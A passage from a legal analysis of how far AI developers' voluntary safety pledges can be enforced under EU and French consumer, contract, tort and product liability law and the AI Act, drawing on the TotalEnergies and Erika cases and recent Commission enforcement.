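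Consumer associations and public authorities can bring these cases, and national law often lets competitors do so too. Consumers harmed by the practice must also have access to compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Business customers cannot use this directive, but Directive 2006/114 protects them from misleading advertising.

A successful claim penalises the false impression but does not enforce the pledge. TotalEnergies could comply by deleting its text, and AFP reports that it planned to replace the text with a factual description of its efforts to date. An AI developer could likewise delete its promise to hold back a model and release the model the next day.

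Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including a company's false claims about its own safety measures. The section prohibits the deception but does not turn the pledge into a contract, and private persons cannot sue under it.

### What a customer may expect from the product

The Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) gives consumers rights against whoever supplies them with software or an online service. The product must match the contract. Under Article 8, it must also have the qualities, including security, that are normal for products of its type and that the consumer can reasonably expect. The court takes account of the trader's public statements, particularly in advertising, when deciding what the consumer can expect.

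It also takes account of statements by businesses earlier in the chain of supply, which helps a claimant whose contract is with a company other than the one that made the pledge. If the teacher in Lyon subscribes through an Irish subsidiary that gets its models from the American parent, she can rely on the parent's public statements. She could not sue the subsidiary for breaking the parent's promise, but she can argue that the promise raised the standard the service she paid for had to meet. A customer of an app built on Mistral's models could use Mistral's statements against the app's seller in the same way.

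The trader is not bound by a public statement if it proves one of three things: that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that someone had corrected it in a comparable way before the sale, or that it could not have influenced the decision to buy. A developer would rely on the third ground if the sentence appeared only on page 15 of a technical policy. Proving that the statement *could not* have influenced the consumer is difficult, though, if newspapers reported the pledge. A general warning in the terms of service does not lower the required standard. The trader must tell the consumer specifically that a particular quality is missing, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately.

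Suppose the developer advertises that it tests every model for security flaws before subscribers can use it, then gives the teacher an untested one. She can ask the developer to fix this free of charge within a reasonable time, for instance by running the test or moving her back to a tested model. If it fails to do so, she can demand a lower price or end the contract, unless the defect is minor. If the problem appears while she is subscribed, the developer has to prove that the service was not defective, so she does not need access to its test records. People who pay with personal data instead of money often have these rights too, except the price reduction.

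The directive is much less useful for a pledge to hold back dangerous models. A model that can break into a hospital's network may still write the teacher's lesson plans perfectly. She could say that she expected to be the customer of a responsible company, but that expectation concerns the company more than the service, so a court would probably not call the service defective on that basis.

French contract law offers a second argument, also open to business customers. French courts give an advertising document contractual force if it is sufficiently precise and detailed and influenced the other party's decision to contract. A brochure that promises a test by an outside laboratory before each new version, with published results, would meet the first condition, but "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" does not. A software company in Lille could meet the second with an internal email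 that gives the tests as the reason for choosing this supplier. If the company's argument succeeds, the promise becomes a term of its contract, and the company can demand the tests or claim damages if the developer skips them.

Timing can defeat this claim, because a pledge published in June cannot have influenced a contract signed in March. A customer who renews every month could argue that she makes a new decision each time, though a judge may think that she just let the subscription run. Business contracts also often state that earlier brochures and statements are not part of the agreement, and a business that signed such a clause will find it difficult to rely on them.

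### A company's own rules as a standard of care

A person who has suffered harm can bring a claim without a contract. Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it. The claimant has to prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them. A company's own safety rules can help prove the fault.

The best-known French example is the case of the *Erika*, a tanker that broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted some 400 kilometres of coast with heavy fuel oil. Total had approved the ship under an inspection system it had voluntarily set up for the vessels it hired. The Paris Court of Appeal found that Total had carried out its inspection imprudently and convicted it of causing pollution, but held that an international convention on oil spills protected it from compensation claims. On 25 September 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld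 the conviction but held that the convention did not protect Total, because Total had acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. Total therefore had to help compensate the victims.

Total was held liable even though its system was voluntary. The system gave Total a power of control over the ship, which the offence required, and Total's fault was using that power carelessly. A developer that tests its models before release has a similar power. Suppose its testers report that a new model can shut down hospital networks, and its managers release the model without reading the report. If attackers then used the model to shut down a hospital in Rouen, the hospital could argue that the developer chose to test the model and did so recklessly. It would not need to show that the developer had promised anyone a test.

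The comparison is limited because the *Erika* judges applied a statute on marine pollution and a convention on oil spills, and did not lay down a general rule that a company is at fault whenever it breaks its own code. Total also had an inspection system in operation, whereas a developer that announces a test and never runs it has not carried out an inspection carelessly. Against such a developer, the hospital would have to use the policy as evidence that the test was feasible and that the developer thought it necessary.

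Fault claims, too, can favour a company that has no rules, since Total would have been harder to convict if it had never looked at the ship. Courts can reduce this unfairness by judging a careless developer against what its more careful competitors do. Belgium's new liability rules, in force since 2025, list good professional practice among the things a judge may consider, and Leyens argues for a similar use of self-imposed standards in Germany. The twelve companies on METR's list provide some evidence of normal industry practice. A company whose policy goes well beyond that practice should also not be at fault merely because it missed its own higher target, since its rules are only evidence of the care required, and the court still has to decide what that care is.

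Causation will often be the harder part. In the TotalEnergies case the associations argued, as a fallback, that the statements about gas and biofuels breached a general duty of care for the environment. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris rejected this argument because the associations had not shown that the messages changed what consumers or decision-makers did and so damaged the atmosphere. A campaign group that accused a developer of lulling the public into accepting dangerous models would fail for the same reason. The hospital in Rouen can show real damage, but must prove that the attack would have failed without this model. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims about AI.

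French law also has a statutory duty of vigilance, which requires very large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment. On 25 June 2026, in a case separate from the one about advertising, the Paris court found TotalEnergies' plan incomplete because it left out emissions from customers' use of its products. The company is appealing (Njeh, 2026, *TotalEnergies fait appel du jugement sur le devoir de vigilance climatique*). It argues that the duty does not extend to what customers do with its fuel, and an AI developer would make the same argument about people who misuse its models. The law applies only to companies with thousands of employees, so Mistral is probably too small to be covered, but the outcome of the appeal may influence how French judges view a supplier's responsibility for what its customers do.

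A successful fault claim brings damages, and sometimes an order to prevent imminent harm. Anyone who has suffered the damage can bring the claim, even without knowing of the pledge, and the law of the country where the damage occurs normally applies. Because damages compensate for injury, a developer that breaks its policy without harming anyone owes no damages.

### Product liability from December 2026

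The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she need not prove fault. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, which were not written with software in mind.

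A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product. A developer that advertises a model as unable to help with cyberattacks therefore raises the level of safety the public is entitled to expect from it. A promise to pause research at some future threshold would do little to raise that level, because it does not describe a particular product.

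The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents if the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge at the time. That defence would not help a developer that skipped a promised test which would have revealed the defect, because it depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the developer knew.

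Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury including recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. A patient whose operation went wrong because attackers had shut down the hospital's computers could sue, but the hospital could not recover the cost of restoring its own records this way. The attackers' part in the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. She still has to convince the court that the model was defective and not merely a capable tool that criminals misused, and there is little case law on this question.

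### What signing the EU's Code of Practice means

The AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires providers of these higher-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how a company can meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content,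 which does not address systemic risk.

In the chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to write and follow a framework for managing systemic risk, which must define the risks the company will accept. Before a model goes on the market, the company must report the risks it found and how it dealt with them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

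That is very close to the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments. For Mistral, which had no framework on METR's list, the Code supplies much of what the Seoul text left to the company. Mistral still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it now has to explain that decision to a regulator that can run its own tests on the model.

Signing the Code does not make it legally binding on the signatory. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but otherwise it must show this by other means. If it cannot, the Commission can punish it for breaching the Act. The Commission must also consider the company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Under Article 93(3), if a developer facing action over a systemic risk offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make them binding by decision. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a procedure for making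 a voluntary safety promise enforceable, but the developer has to offer the promise to the Commission, and publishing a policy on its website is not such an offer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine for these providers is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It could therefore keep a dangerous model away from users across the EU, which hardly any private claimant could do.

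The European Commission began using its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission has not named the recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data.

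In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. This matters for safety pledges because a developer can be vague in public about whether it followed its own policy, but must answer the Commission accurately.

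Several organisations and researchers want the Commission to go faster. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, they called on it to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. That criticism is justified as long as the Commission mainly asks questions, though a few months is a short time to investigate and fine a company. Investigators may also have more than five years to impose a fine, because draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) would restart the five-year time limit after certain investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years.

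### Whether a private person can rely on the AI Act

An individual can report a suspected breach to the Commission, which has opened a complaints tool and a separate one for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies that build products on someone else's model also have a channel. An engineer who knows that her employer skipped an evaluation could achieve more with one report than an outsider could with a lawsuit, because the Commission can demand the documents. But none of these tools entitles the complainant to a particular decision, and any fine goes into public funds.

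The Act contains no right to damages either, so a claimant has to find one in national law. In France, a breach of a legal duty is normally a fault under Article 1240, so a hospital that proves an infringement of Article 55 would then need to prove only its loss and the causal link. German law is more selective, because section 823(2) of the Civil Code requires the claimant to show that the rule was meant to protect people like her, and not only the public. The hospital can argue that a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks exists to protect their targets. The developer will answer that "systemic" risks are by definition risks to society as a whole, and that the legislature assigned enforcement to the Commission.

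In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice gave claimants a more general argument. A fruit grower wanted to stop a competitor from selling grapes under the wrong name, contrary to an EU regulation on quality standards. The Court held that he must be able to enforce the regulation in a civil court, because private lawsuits help to make such rules effective. The AI Act is also a regulation, so a developer that spends heavily on evaluations could use *Muñoz* against a competitor that does not. Its argument would be weaker than the fruit grower's, because a judge can check the name on a box of grapes much more easily than whether a company has adequately reduced a systemic risk. If the breach harms consumers, an association may also be able to sue, because the Act is now on the list of laws that can be enforced through representative actions.

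All of these claims concern the duties in the Act. If a developer has promised more than the Act requires, such as pausing its research until outside experts agree that it is safe to continue, the claimant cannot use the Act to enforce the extra commitment.
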